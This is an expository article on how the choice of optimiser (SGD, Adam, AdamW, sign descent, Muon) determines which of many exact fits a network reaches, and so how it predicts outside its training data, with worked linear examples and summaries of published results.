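# How the choice of optimiser affects whether trained networks extrapolate or interpolate

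## What extrapolation and interpolation mean, and what an optimiser does

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples and changes the weights a little at a time until its outputs match the answers. The optimiser is the rule for making each change. Most work on optimisers concerns how quickly a network fits its examples, measured in steps or computing time. But the optimiser may also affect what the network does on inputs unlike any in its training data.

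In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) built a small example in which the choice of optimiser affects whether a network extrapolates. Their network has seven input channels and seven output channels, a toy version of a system that handles text, images and sound. It must map each of the numbers 1 to 4 to a fixed vector, whichever channels are used. Each input channel encodes the four numbers in its own way. The training data pair input channel *j* only with output channels *j* and *j* + 1, so 14 of the 49 possible pairings occur and the other 35 never do. They trained the network once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a basic optimiser, and once with Spectral GD, a simplified form of the newer optimiser Muon. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly. On the 35 unseen pairings, the SGD network produced the right vectors, but the Spectral GD network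 mostly did not.

The two networks had the same architecture, data and final training loss, so an engineer who looked only at the loss would have had no reason to prefer either.

### Exact fit, range and convex hull

Whether the SGD network "extrapolated" depends on the definition, and the literature switches between definitions without much warning.

In numerical analysis, to interpolate a function is to find another function that passes through its known values. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) carries this usage over to networks. Given points $x_i$ and values $y_i = f(x_i)$, training looks for the network $g$ that minimises

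$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |g(x_i) - y_i|^p ,$$

and the result is an "interpolant" of $f$. The word describes the fit to the training set here, and it carries no information about where new inputs lie. Learning theorists use it the same way when they speak of the "interpolation regime", in which the training loss is zero. So does *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026), which is about improving a network after it has reached that point. Both of the seven-channel networks interpolate in this sense. "Exact fit" is a less confusing name for it.

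In the everyday sense, a network interpolates within the range of its training data and extrapolates outside it. A network trained on temperatures from 0 to 30 degrees interpolates at 17 and extrapolates at 45. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network on $\sin(x)$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. Its relative error was 0.3% inside the training window and 155.9% outside. A good fit inside the window doesn't determine how the function continues outside it. For example, the sine's degree-9 Taylor polynomial differs from the sine by less than 1.1% across the window, but at $3\pi$, where the sine is 0, the polynomial is about 796.

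If two candidate functions differ only slightly inside the training window, no method can reliably tell them apart from a limited amount of noisy data. Suppose they differ there by $\varepsilon$ (root mean square), and the data are $n$ points with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Aguilar and colleagues prove that any procedure for choosing between the candidates, including cross-validation, picks the right one with probability at most $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/2\sigma)$ when the true function is the one it identifies less reliably. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 points and a difference one-fiftieth the size of the noise, the bound is 54%, barely better than guessing.

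Something other than the data must then determine what the network predicts outside the training window. In the experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, it was the choice of input features. When they gave the same architecture $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ instead of $x$, its error beyond the window fell to 0.3%. These features map the number line onto a circle, where every test point lies among the training points. So whether an input counts as inside or outside the training range depends on the features used to describe it.

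With more than one input variable, "between the training points" usually means inside their convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched round the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) applied this definition literally in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and concluded that modern networks practically never interpolate.

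A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction. This is less likely in two dimensions than in hundreds, where there are so many directions that a new point is almost always extreme in at least one. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi for points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if it is below. At $d = 100$ the threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a tiny colour photograph has thousands of dimensions.

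Real images behave much the same way. The three researchers took the internal activations of an image classifier, kept 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 dimensions at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. For CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, the share was 92% with 10 dimensions, 21% with 20 and zero with 30. For ImageNet, with a million training images, it was 90%, 26% and 1%. Networks still classify test images outside the hull well, so lying outside it can hardly be what makes a network fail. Since nearly every input lies outside the hull, this criterion can't distinguish easy inputs from hard ones.

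Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that this draws the hull in the wrong space. Images that vary along a few underlying factors lie on a curved surface in the high-dimensional space, and a point halfway along a curve lies off the straight line between its ends. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the last hidden layer of some small classifiers from 128 dimensions to 8, in some cases 4, without losing accuracy, and the vast majority of test images fell inside the hull in the compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had already considered curved data. In their simulations, new points rarely fell inside the hull even when the data lay on a one-dimensional curve, because the chance of falling inside depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

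I'

The compressed description of an image can lie inside the hull while the image lies outside, and the network's prediction is the same either way. Bonnasse-Gahot also found no obvious relation between the share of test images in the hull and a network's accuracy. Accuracy was more closely related to how near the test images were to individual training examples.

### New combinations, shared rules and distribution shift

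Much of the novelty that matters in practice is a new combination of familiar parts. Suppose the training inputs are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the test input is (1, 1). Each coordinate of the test input is within its training range, but the pair is new and lies just outside the training inputs' convex hull, which is a triangle. Likewise, training in the seven-channel task includes every input channel and every output channel but leaves out 35 pairings.

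The terms can also describe whether a network reaches its answers by one rule that covers all cases or by separate solutions for the cases it has met. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) connects this with where an input lies relative to the training data, on the grounds that a system with only local fits will often fail outside the "envelope" of that data. It discusses an example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which a network trained on even numbers handles new even numbers but fails on odd ones. The number 7 lies between 6 and 8 on the number line, but if the network receives the numbers as binary digits, 7 ends in 1, a final digit that never appeared in training.

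*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) treats a network's prediction as interpolation among training examples, with the similarity between examples measured through the network's gradients. After a network was trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, those digits formed well-separated clusters under this measure, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 did not.

A network that has learned a shared rule and one that has memorised individual cases can give identical outputs on the whole training set, so only testing on a new kind of input can distinguish them. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret their result as SGD finding the common mapping and Spectral GD memorising the 14 pairings.

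Distribution shift is a statistical notion that doesn't coincide with any of these. It occurs when the test data come from a different probability distribution over inputs and labels than the training data, and the test inputs are then called out-of-distribution (OOD). Scans from a new hospital's machine can be OOD even if every pixel value stays within its range in the training data. A shift may also consist only of changed proportions, such as more cows on beaches and fewer on grass. A new photograph from the same source as the training set is not OOD, although it will nearly always lie outside the convex hull of the training data.

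### The update rules

The loss is a number that measures the network's error on the training data. Its gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Each training step computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights in a direction that should lower the loss. The optimisers below differ in how they turn this gradient into a step.

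Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, set out several of the rules for a single weight matrix, and their notation makes comparison easy. Let $W_t$ be the matrix at step $t$, $G_t$ its gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. SGD is then

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, G_t .$$

It normalises nothing: a weight with a gradient four times as large moves four times as far.

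Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum in which older gradients fade by a factor $\mu$ at each step:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, M_t .$$

This smooths out the noise between batches and still leaves the relative sizes of the gradients alone.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, with all operations entry by entry:

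$$M_t = \beta_1 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) G_t, \qquad V_t = \beta_2 V_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) G_t^2,$$

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat M_t = \frac{M_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat V_t = \frac{V_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

The hats indicate a correction for both averages starting at zero, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the recent size of that gradient, so making all gradients a thousand times larger would not change the steps, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. The step size depends on how consistent the gradient is. A weight whose gradient alternates between +4 and −4 has an average near zero and hardly moves, while one with a steady gradient of 0.01 moves by about $\eta$ at each step.

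Without the averaging ($\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$), Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by exactly $\eta$. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam's first step is a sign-descent step whatever the values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. Theorists often study sign descent instead of Adam.

AdamW adds weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights towards zero, at a rate $\lambda$:

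$$W_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda) W_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t} + \epsilon}.$$

AdamW normalises the gradient as Adam does, but applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights, as a separate step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced it because the older practice added the decay term to the gradient, where Adam's division weakened it for weights with large gradients. The two versions are equivalent for SGD once the decay coefficient $\lambda$ is rescaled by the learning rate, but not for Adam, where the separate version cut test error on image classification by 15% in relative terms. The result of comparing SGD with Adam can therefore depend partly on how each handled weight decay.

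Shampoo treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and not as a list. It accumulates two matrices, one for the rows of the gradient and one for the columns:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + G_t G_t^\top, \quad R_t = R_{t-1} + G_t^\top G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, L_t^{-1/4} G_t R_t^{-1/4}.$$

Shampoo normalises whole directions in the space of rows and columns, so it takes account of how the gradients of different weights vary together.

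Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced for the hidden layers of networks, needs one more idea. Any matrix can stand as a product $U \Sigma V^\top$, the singular value decomposition: a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular directions, and another rotation or reflection. The stretch factors are the singular values. Muon forms the momentum matrix $M_t$ as above, decomposes it and discards the stretch:

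$$M_t = U_t \Sigma_t V_t^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U_t V_t^\top .$$

It normalises the strength of every direction in the update to one. Spectral GD does the same to the raw gradient, without momentum.

An exact decomposition at every step would take too much computation, so working versions of Muon approximate it. The PyTorch documentation page *Muon* gives a default of five rounds, each of which replaces a singular value $s$ with $3.4445s - 4.775s^3 + 2.0315s^5$. This polynomial turns 1 into about 0.70, so the values end up near one but not exactly at it. PyTorch also restricts Muon to the weight matrices of hidden layers and recommends a standard method such as AdamW for biases and embeddings, so a network described as "trained with Muon" has usually been trained with two optimisers.

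Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, found a common form behind these rules. With the averaging switched off, each one picks the step $\Delta W$ that minimises

$$\langle G, \Delta W\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Delta W\|^2 ,$$

that is, the predicted change in the loss plus a penalty on the size of the step (here $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and has nothing to do with weight decay). The rules differ in the norm $\|\cdot\|$, the measure of size. With the square root of the sum of squared entries, the answer is gradient descent. With the largest single entry, it is sign descent. With the largest singular value, it is $UV^\top$, the step that Shampoo takes without accumulation and that Spectral GD takes by design.

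### One step by hand

Suppose a layer has four weights in a 2 × 2 matrix, and the gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, SGD lowers the top-left weight by 0.4 and the bottom-right weight by 0.1, keeping the gradient's ratio of 4 to 1. Sign descent replaces 4 and 1 by their signs, so it lowers both weights by 0.1. For Muon, the gradient matrix is diagonal with singular values 4 and 1, so $U$, $V$ and $UV^\top$ are all the identity matrix, and Muon also lowers both weights by 0.1.

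On a diagonal gradient, then, sign descent and Muon coincide. Now turn the same gradient by 45 degrees:

$$G' = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are still 4 and 1, but they belong to the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead of the coordinate axes. SGD again keeps the ratio of 4 to 1. Muon again gives the identity matrix, with equal strength in both directions. All four entries of $G'$ are positive, however, so sign descent gives

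$$\operatorname{sign}(G') = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are 2 and 0. Every weight moves by the same amount, and yet the step does nothing to the layer's response to an input along (1, −1). The weaker direction, which SGD would have changed a little and Muon as much as the stronger one, gets no change at all. Sign descent and Muon both "equalise" the update, but sign descent equalises single weights and Muon equalises directions.

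### One minimum or many

The choice of optimiser would not affect the trained network if the loss had a single lowest point and every optimiser reached it. For example, with one weight $w$ and the loss $(w-3)^2$, every optimiser that converges to the minimum ends at $w = 3$, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have relied too heavily on this picture from convex optimisation, the study of bowl-shaped losses, and so judge optimisers mainly by speed.

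Two optimisers can reach different solutions even with only two weights and one training example. Suppose the prediction is $4w_1 + w_2$ and the target is 17. Any pair of weights on the line $4w_1 + w_2 = 17$ fits exactly. The gradient always points along (4, 1), so gradient descent from (0, 0) travels in that direction and stops at (4, 1), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Sign descent from the same start, with small steps, travels along (1, 1) and stops at (3.4, 3.4). Both have zero training loss, but for the new input (0, 1), the first network predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.4. The loss is still convex, but it is shaped like a straight trough instead of a bowl, so it has many minima and the optimiser affects which one training reaches.

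Large networks have many global minima, since they often have far more weights than the data can determine. Their losses are also non-convex, so different update rules can take the same starting weights to different regions. Vasudeva and colleagues call a training method's resulting preference for some global minima over others its *implicit bias*, which is implicit because no term in the loss specifies it. The bias matters only where the minima compute different functions. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, for example, changes the weights but not the function.

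In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) measured such differences on real data, using networks that forecast how much the share prices of large American companies fluctuate from day to day. They trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, using the same starting weights and batch order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the predictions of networks trained with two different optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those of repeated runs with either optimiser alone. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer. The predictions differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. These networks are a less exact example than the seven-channel one, because they matched in test error on noisy data and did not fit their training data exactly. Their predictions also differed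 on artificial inputs that had a shock on one past day and average values on all the others.

Minima reached by different optimisers can be connected by a continuous path through weight space along which the loss stays low. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) found such a path between a language model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon. On text like the training data, the loss along the path barely rose above a straight line between the losses at its two ends. On a different collection of text, the loss fell below that line for part of the path. Weights with nearly the same loss on the training distribution can therefore have different losses on another distribution.

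Training may also stop before reaching a minimum. Cortesi and colleagues continued training one of their SGD networks at a tenth of the original learning rate. The maximum curvature of the loss rose from about 29 to 85, and the loss kept falling. The original step size had prevented the network from moving further, so the learning rate is part of the implicit bias, along with the update formula.

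## From 2017: how the optimiser picks one solution among many that fit

For a linear model with many exact fits, a few lines of algebra show which fit gradient descent (GD) reaches and on which inputs another exact fit can give a different answer. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) built on this algebra to argue that Adam and similar optimisers learn worse solutions than SGD. Most later theory either extends this argument to other losses, optimisers and networks or disputes it.

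### Linear regression from a zero start

Put the $n$ training inputs into a matrix $X$, one per row, and their targets into a vector $y$. The model predicts $w \cdot x$, and training minimises $\frac{1}{2}\|Xw - y\|^2$. The gradient of this loss is

$$X^\top (Xw - y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i ,$$

a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on it.

If GD starts at $w = 0$, every step adds some combination of training inputs to the weights, so $w$ never leaves their span, the set of all such combinations. When the inputs are linearly independent, the span contains exactly one exact fit:

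$$w_{\text{GD}} = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y .$$

Let $w'$ be any other exact fit, and let $v = w' - w_{\text{GD}}$. Both fit the data, so $Xv = y - y = 0$, which means that $v$ is orthogonal to every training input. It is then also orthogonal to $w_{\text{GD}}$, which is a combination of those inputs, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|w'\|^2 = \|w_{\text{GD}}\|^2 + \|v\|^2 .$$

GD therefore reaches the exact fit of least Euclidean norm, although the loss contains no term for the norm.

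The same vector $v$ determines where the two fits disagree. Any new input $x$ is the sum of a part $x_\parallel$ in the span of the training inputs and a part $x_\perp$ orthogonal to it, and the predictions differ by $v \cdot x = v \cdot x_\perp$. All exact fits therefore agree on every input in the span, however far it lies from the training data, but they can disagree on any input outside it. For GD, $w_{\text{GD}} \cdot x_\perp = 0$, so directions absent from the training data have no effect on the prediction. This is sensible unless the correct output depends on those directions.

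Wilson and colleagues point out that the argument also covers SGD, momentum and the conjugate gradient method, since their steps only combine gradients and earlier weights. But the argument depends on the starting weights. If they are not zero, GD never changes the part of them that is orthogonal to the training inputs, so that part remains in the trained model.

Sign descent, the simplified model of Adam, leaves the span of the inputs, because the signs of a combination of inputs are not in general a combination of inputs. Suppose again that there is a single training point, now with $x = (2, 1)$ and $y = 5$, so that the exact fits are the weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$. GD stops at $w = (2, 1)$, and sign descent with small steps stops at $w = (5/3, 5/3)$. Both fit the training point, so their difference, $(1/3, -2/3)$, is orthogonal to $x$. Their predictions therefore agree on multiples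 of $x$ and differ on all other inputs.

At $(4, 2)$, twice the training input, both models predict 10. At $(0, 3)$, GD's model predicts 3 and sign descent's predicts 5. The input $(0, 3)$ is the sum of $(1.2, 0.6)$, which is 0.6 times the training input, and $(-1.2, 2.4)$, which is orthogonal to it. Both models give 3 for the first part. For the second, GD's model gives 0 and sign descent's gives 2. Whether either prediction is correct at $(0, 3)$ depends on the true function. If it is $2x_1 + x_2$, the answer is 3, but if it is $5x_2$, the answer is 15 and both models are wrong.

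Sign descent's solution also depends on the coordinates. If we rotate the plane so that the training input lies along the first axis, at $(\sqrt{5}, 0)$, the second weight has zero gradient and stays at zero. Sign descent then reaches the same solution as GD and predicts 3 for the rotated version of $(0, 3)$. Rotation never changes GD's predictions. Using an optimiser that treats each weight separately, as Adam does, therefore means implicitly assuming that the given coordinates are meaningful.

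### A problem on which adaptive methods fail

Wilson and colleagues wanted an example in which this difference ruins the predictions. They compared GD and SGD with Adam, RMSProp (roughly Adam without momentum) and AdaGrad, which sums all past squared gradients instead of averaging the recent ones. These last three methods are adaptive, meaning they scale each weight's step according to the history of its gradients.

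There is no general formula for the solution that adaptive methods reach, so the argument uses a special case. Let $s = \operatorname{sign}(X^\top y)$, and suppose that $Xs = cy$ for some number $c$, so that $s$ fits the data after rescaling. At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-X^\top y$. Adaptive methods divide each entry by its own size, so the first step is a multiple of $s$. The predictions are then a multiple of $y$, so the next gradient is a multiple of $X^\top y$ and the next step is also a multiple of $s$. All three adaptive methods therefore move along $s$ until they fit the data.

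Each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is positive with probability $p$, slightly more than one half. The first feature equals the label, and the second and third always equal 1. Each example also has private features, which equal 1 for that example and 0 for every other. A positive example has one private feature, and a negative example has five. The first feature is enough to classify every example correctly, and the private features are useless for new data.

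The condition $Xs = cy$ holds here with $c = 4$, so the adaptive methods give every feature in the training set a weight of $+1/4$ or $-1/4$. A negative training example gets $-1/4$ from the label feature, $+2/4$ from the two constant features and $-5/4$ from its five private features, which add up to the correct $-1$. A new negative example's private features never occurred in training, so their weights are still zero. Its score is $-1/4 + 2/4 = +1/4$, and the classifier labels it positive. The classifier labels every new example positive, so its error rate is $1 - p$, which can be arbitrarily close to one half.

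GD makes no errors on new examples. With six positive and four negative training examples, for instance, the least-norm solution gives the label feature a weight of 0.76 and each constant feature 0.09. A new positive example then scores 0.93 and a new negative one −0.58. Every training example contributes to the label feature's gradient in the same direction, while only one contributes to each private feature's gradient. GD preserves the resulting difference in gradient size, which the adaptive methods remove.

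The test examples come from the same source as the training examples. In a formal version of the construction, both are drawn from one large finite pool. But a new example's private features are orthogonal to all the training inputs, so even an ordinary test example has a large part outside their span. The result is also sensitive to the details of the construction. The special case applies because of the ratio of five private features to one, and GD succeeds because the useful feature is the one that all examples share. The example proves that an adaptive method can fail badly where GD succeeds, but not how often real data look like this.

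### Four deep-learning tasks

Wilson and colleagues trained networks on four tasks with real data, five times with each optimiser. The tasks were classifying the small photographs of CIFAR-10, predicting the next character in *War and Peace*, and parsing sentences (working out their grammatical structure) by two different methods. Lower numbers are better on every task except discriminative parsing, which is scored by F1 (a measure of accuracy).

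| Task and measure | SGD | SGD with momentum | AdaGrad | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test error (%) | 7.65 | 7.74 | 11.34 | 9.60 | 9.78 |
| *War and Peace*, test loss | 1.212 | 1.218 | 1.233 | 1.214 | 1.229 |
| Discriminative parsing, F1 | 91.24 | 91.16 | 90.18 | not run | 91.11 |
| Generative parsing, perplexity | 5.09 | 5.13 | 5.24 | 5.28 | 5.35 |

SGD did best on every task, though RMSProp was very close on *War and Peace* and Adam on discriminative parsing. Adam's results here are after tuning, and with default settings its error on CIFAR-10 was 12.02%.

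Some tasks support an explanation by implicit bias better than others. On CIFAR-10, SGD eventually had the lower training error as well, so part of its advantage may be that it fitted the training data better. Generative parsing gives stronger support, because Adam had one of the best results on the training set and the worst on held-out data. In discriminative parsing, Adam reached its best held-out score after 6 epochs (passes through the data), while SGD took 18 epochs to match it and 31 to reach its own best. Adam's training score kept improving long after its held-out score peaked.

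Wilson and colleagues tuned the initial learning rate and the schedule for reducing it, and left all other settings at their defaults. They had found that those two settings mattered most, and tuning every setting would have taken too much compute.

### The objection from tuning

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, argued that this choice produced the ranking. Their starting point is that some optimisers contain others as special cases. SGD is momentum with the momentum setting at zero. Adam contains momentum in a less obvious way, through the constant $\epsilon$ in its denominator. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat V_t}$, then

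$$\eta\, \frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t} + \epsilon} \approx \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\, \hat M_t ,$$

and Adam takes the same steps as SGD with momentum at a learning rate of about $\eta/\epsilon$. With a perfect search over all its settings, Adam can't do worse than momentum on whatever measure the search optimises.

Choi and colleagues tested whether a realistic search finds such settings by rerunning the CIFAR-10 experiment with the code that Wilson and colleagues had released. When they searched only over the initial learning rate, RMSProp and Adam again had the higher test error. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimisers reached nearly identical test errors. In Choi and colleagues' own training set-up, tuning the learning-rate schedule was enough to close the gap. Across four further tasks, with tens to hundreds of trials for each optimiser, the more general optimiser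 never did worse than its special cases, within the error bars. On one of these tasks, training a transformer language model, Adam did clearly better than momentum and reached the target error in 60% of the steps momentum needed.

The best values of $\epsilon$ in these experiments spanned ten orders of magnitude. For a large image classifier, the best result came from NAdam, a variant of Adam, with $\epsilon = 9475$, whereas the usual default is $10^{-8}$. At that value the denominator is practically the same for every weight, so the method barely adapts its step size to individual weights. Some of the agreement between tuned optimisers may therefore come from tuning Adam until it behaves like SGD. Choi and colleagues accept a version of this point, saying that their results don't conflict with the earlier ones if Adam with the default $\epsilon$ and Adam with a tuned $\epsilon$ count as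 two different optimisers. But making Adam behave like SGD can't be the whole explanation, because tuning the schedule alone also closed the gap on CIFAR-10.

The objection considerably weakens the experimental claim of 2017 but does not affect the algebra. It also concerns test data of the same kind as the validation data used for tuning. Even if tuning makes two optimisers perform equally well on such data, their networks may still disagree on other inputs.

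### Very wide networks

The linear argument carries over to neural networks in one extreme case. When a network is very wide, training hardly changes any single weight, and the network's output stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \phi(x)\,(\theta - \theta_0), \qquad \phi(x) = \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) .$$

This is linear regression with the features $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* (Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart, 2020) proves that, when training with squared error, GD reaches the exact fit that minimises a norm derived from $\phi$, plus a remainder from the random start. An adaptive method such as AdaGrad multiplies the gradient by a matrix $D$. In a case the paper solves explicitly, such a method reaches the exact fit that minimises a different norm,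 which depends on $D$. The two trained networks agree at the training inputs but can differ everywhere else. Unlike the construction with private features, this doesn't require a specially designed training set.

What remains from the random starting weights is unrelated to the labels, so it generally harms predictions on new inputs. In a network with $L$ layers, its size grows as the $L$th power of the scale of the starting weights. Nonnenmacher and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, all to the same training error of $10^{-5}$, and found that test performance depended considerably on both the optimiser and the starting scale. A comparison of optimisers should therefore use the same starting weights for each.

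### Classification and the margin

Classifiers are usually trained with a loss that has no minimum. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the logistic loss on an example is $\log(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i})$. If some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, the data are called separable, and doubling that $w$ lowers the loss. Training therefore makes the weights grow without limit, but only their direction affects the predicted labels.

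Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of GD's weights converges to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) describe this as the first result of its kind. Once the weights are large, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}$, so the examples closest to the boundary outweigh all others. The weights accumulate combinations of those examples, and a classifier that is such a combination, with positive coefficients, has the largest Euclidean margin. The starting weights don't affect the limiting direction, because the weights grow until their starting values are negligible.

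Gunasekar and colleagues, also in 2018, extended this to a whole family of optimisers. As described earlier, GD, sign descent and Spectral GD each take the steepest step under a particular norm. For a linear classifier on separable data, steepest descent under a norm $\|\cdot\|$ approaches the solution of

$$\max_{\|w\| \le 1}\ \min_i\ y_i\, w \cdot x_i .$$

With the Euclidean norm, this is the classical maximum-margin classifier. With sign descent, the norm is the largest absolute weight, $\|w\|_\infty$. This norm constrains the weights, so the distance from a point to the boundary is the smallest sum of absolute changes in its coordinates that moves it onto the boundary.

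A single training point again separates the two. Label $(2, 1)$ positive, and consider classifiers of the form $\operatorname{sign}(w \cdot x)$. Among weights of Euclidean length 1, $w \cdot (2, 1)$ is largest when $w$ points along $(2, 1)$. Among weights with no entry larger than 1, it is largest at $w = (1, 1)$. Now take the new point $(-2, 3)$:

$$(2, 1) \cdot (-2, 3) = -1, \qquad (1, 1) \cdot (-2, 3) = +1 .$$

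Gradient descent's limiting classifier labels the point negative, while sign descent's labels it positive. The two classifiers disagree on every point in the wedges between their boundary lines, and these wedges cover about a tenth of all directions in the plane.

Adam is not exactly steepest descent under any norm, since it divides one running average by another. But Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam with $\epsilon = 0$ has the same limit as sign descent, which is the solution with the largest margin relative to its biggest weight. They assume that each step uses all the data, that the learning rate falls to zero but sums to infinity, that $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$, and that no entry of the first gradient is zero.

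Adam also approaches its limit faster. When the learning rate falls as $t^{-a}$ with $a$ below 1, its gap to the largest possible margin shrinks at least as fast as a power of the number of steps $t$. GD's gap shrinks about as fast as $1/\log t$, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps. After any realistic amount of training, GD may still be some distance from the classifier that the theorem describes.

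### The dispute over epsilon

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) had earlier proved the opposite bias for Adam in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*. With $\epsilon$ kept positive and momentum left out, they showed that Adam and RMSProp tend towards maximising the Euclidean margin, as GD does. AdaGrad does not, because its sum of squared gradients never fades and keeps scaling the weights unequally, and its limit depends on where training starts.

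Both theorems are correct. As the loss goes to zero, so do the gradients, and eventually $\sqrt{\hat V_t}$ is much smaller than any fixed $\epsilon$. From then on, Adam divides every entry by nearly the same number and moves like GD. A theorem about infinitely many steps always includes this final phase, even if $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$ and no one trains long enough to reach it. Zhang and colleagues left $\epsilon$ out for this reason.

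They also tested whether omitting $\epsilon$ matters, using 50 random points in 50 dimensions with random labels. They generated ten such datasets and used the one on which the two maximum-margin classifiers differed most. After a million steps, Adam had approached the maximum-coordinate margin both with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and without it, and GD had approached the Euclidean margin.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out when each description applies. Suppose the learning rate falls as $t^{-a}$ with $a$ between 1/3 and 1. Adam's individual steps start to resemble GD's after a number of steps of order

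$$\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{1/(1-a)} ,$$

but at that time the classifier still has nearly the largest maximum-coordinate margin. Reaching a given Euclidean margin beyond what such classifiers have takes far longer, a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. For $a = 1/2$, reducing $\epsilon$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ roughly quadruples the first time and squares the second. If the learning rate falls as $1/t$, the second time grows exponentially in a power of $1/\epsilon$.

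The delay occurs because the weights have grown to a size of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ by the time Adam's steps start to resemble GD's, and turning such a long vector requires movement of comparable length. GD on separable data keeps slowing down, so the distance it covers grows only as the logarithm of its summed learning rates. In experiments on eight datasets of 64 points in 128 dimensions, with $\epsilon = 10^{-11}$, about 83% of the difference between the two margins remained after Adam's steps had become almost identical in direction to GD's.

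The size of $\epsilon$ therefore affects which classifier Adam reaches. Over any practical length of training on such problems, the maximum-coordinate margin better describes the result with the default $\epsilon$, while the Euclidean margin better describes it with the large tuned values that Choi and colleagues found. Training slowly shifts from one classifier to the other while the training error is already zero, and this shift can make predictions on new data better or worse.

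AdamW's weight decay keeps the weights from growing without limit. A weight stops growing when the decay $\eta\lambda|w|$ equals the step of about $\eta$, which happens at $|w| = 1/\lambda$. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xie and Li proved in 2024 that if AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the optimality conditions for minimising the loss under a limit on the largest weight. For the single point $(2, 1)$, the solution is the corner $(1/\lambda, 1/\lambda)$, which has the same direction as Adam's solution.

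### Networks with several layers, and Muon

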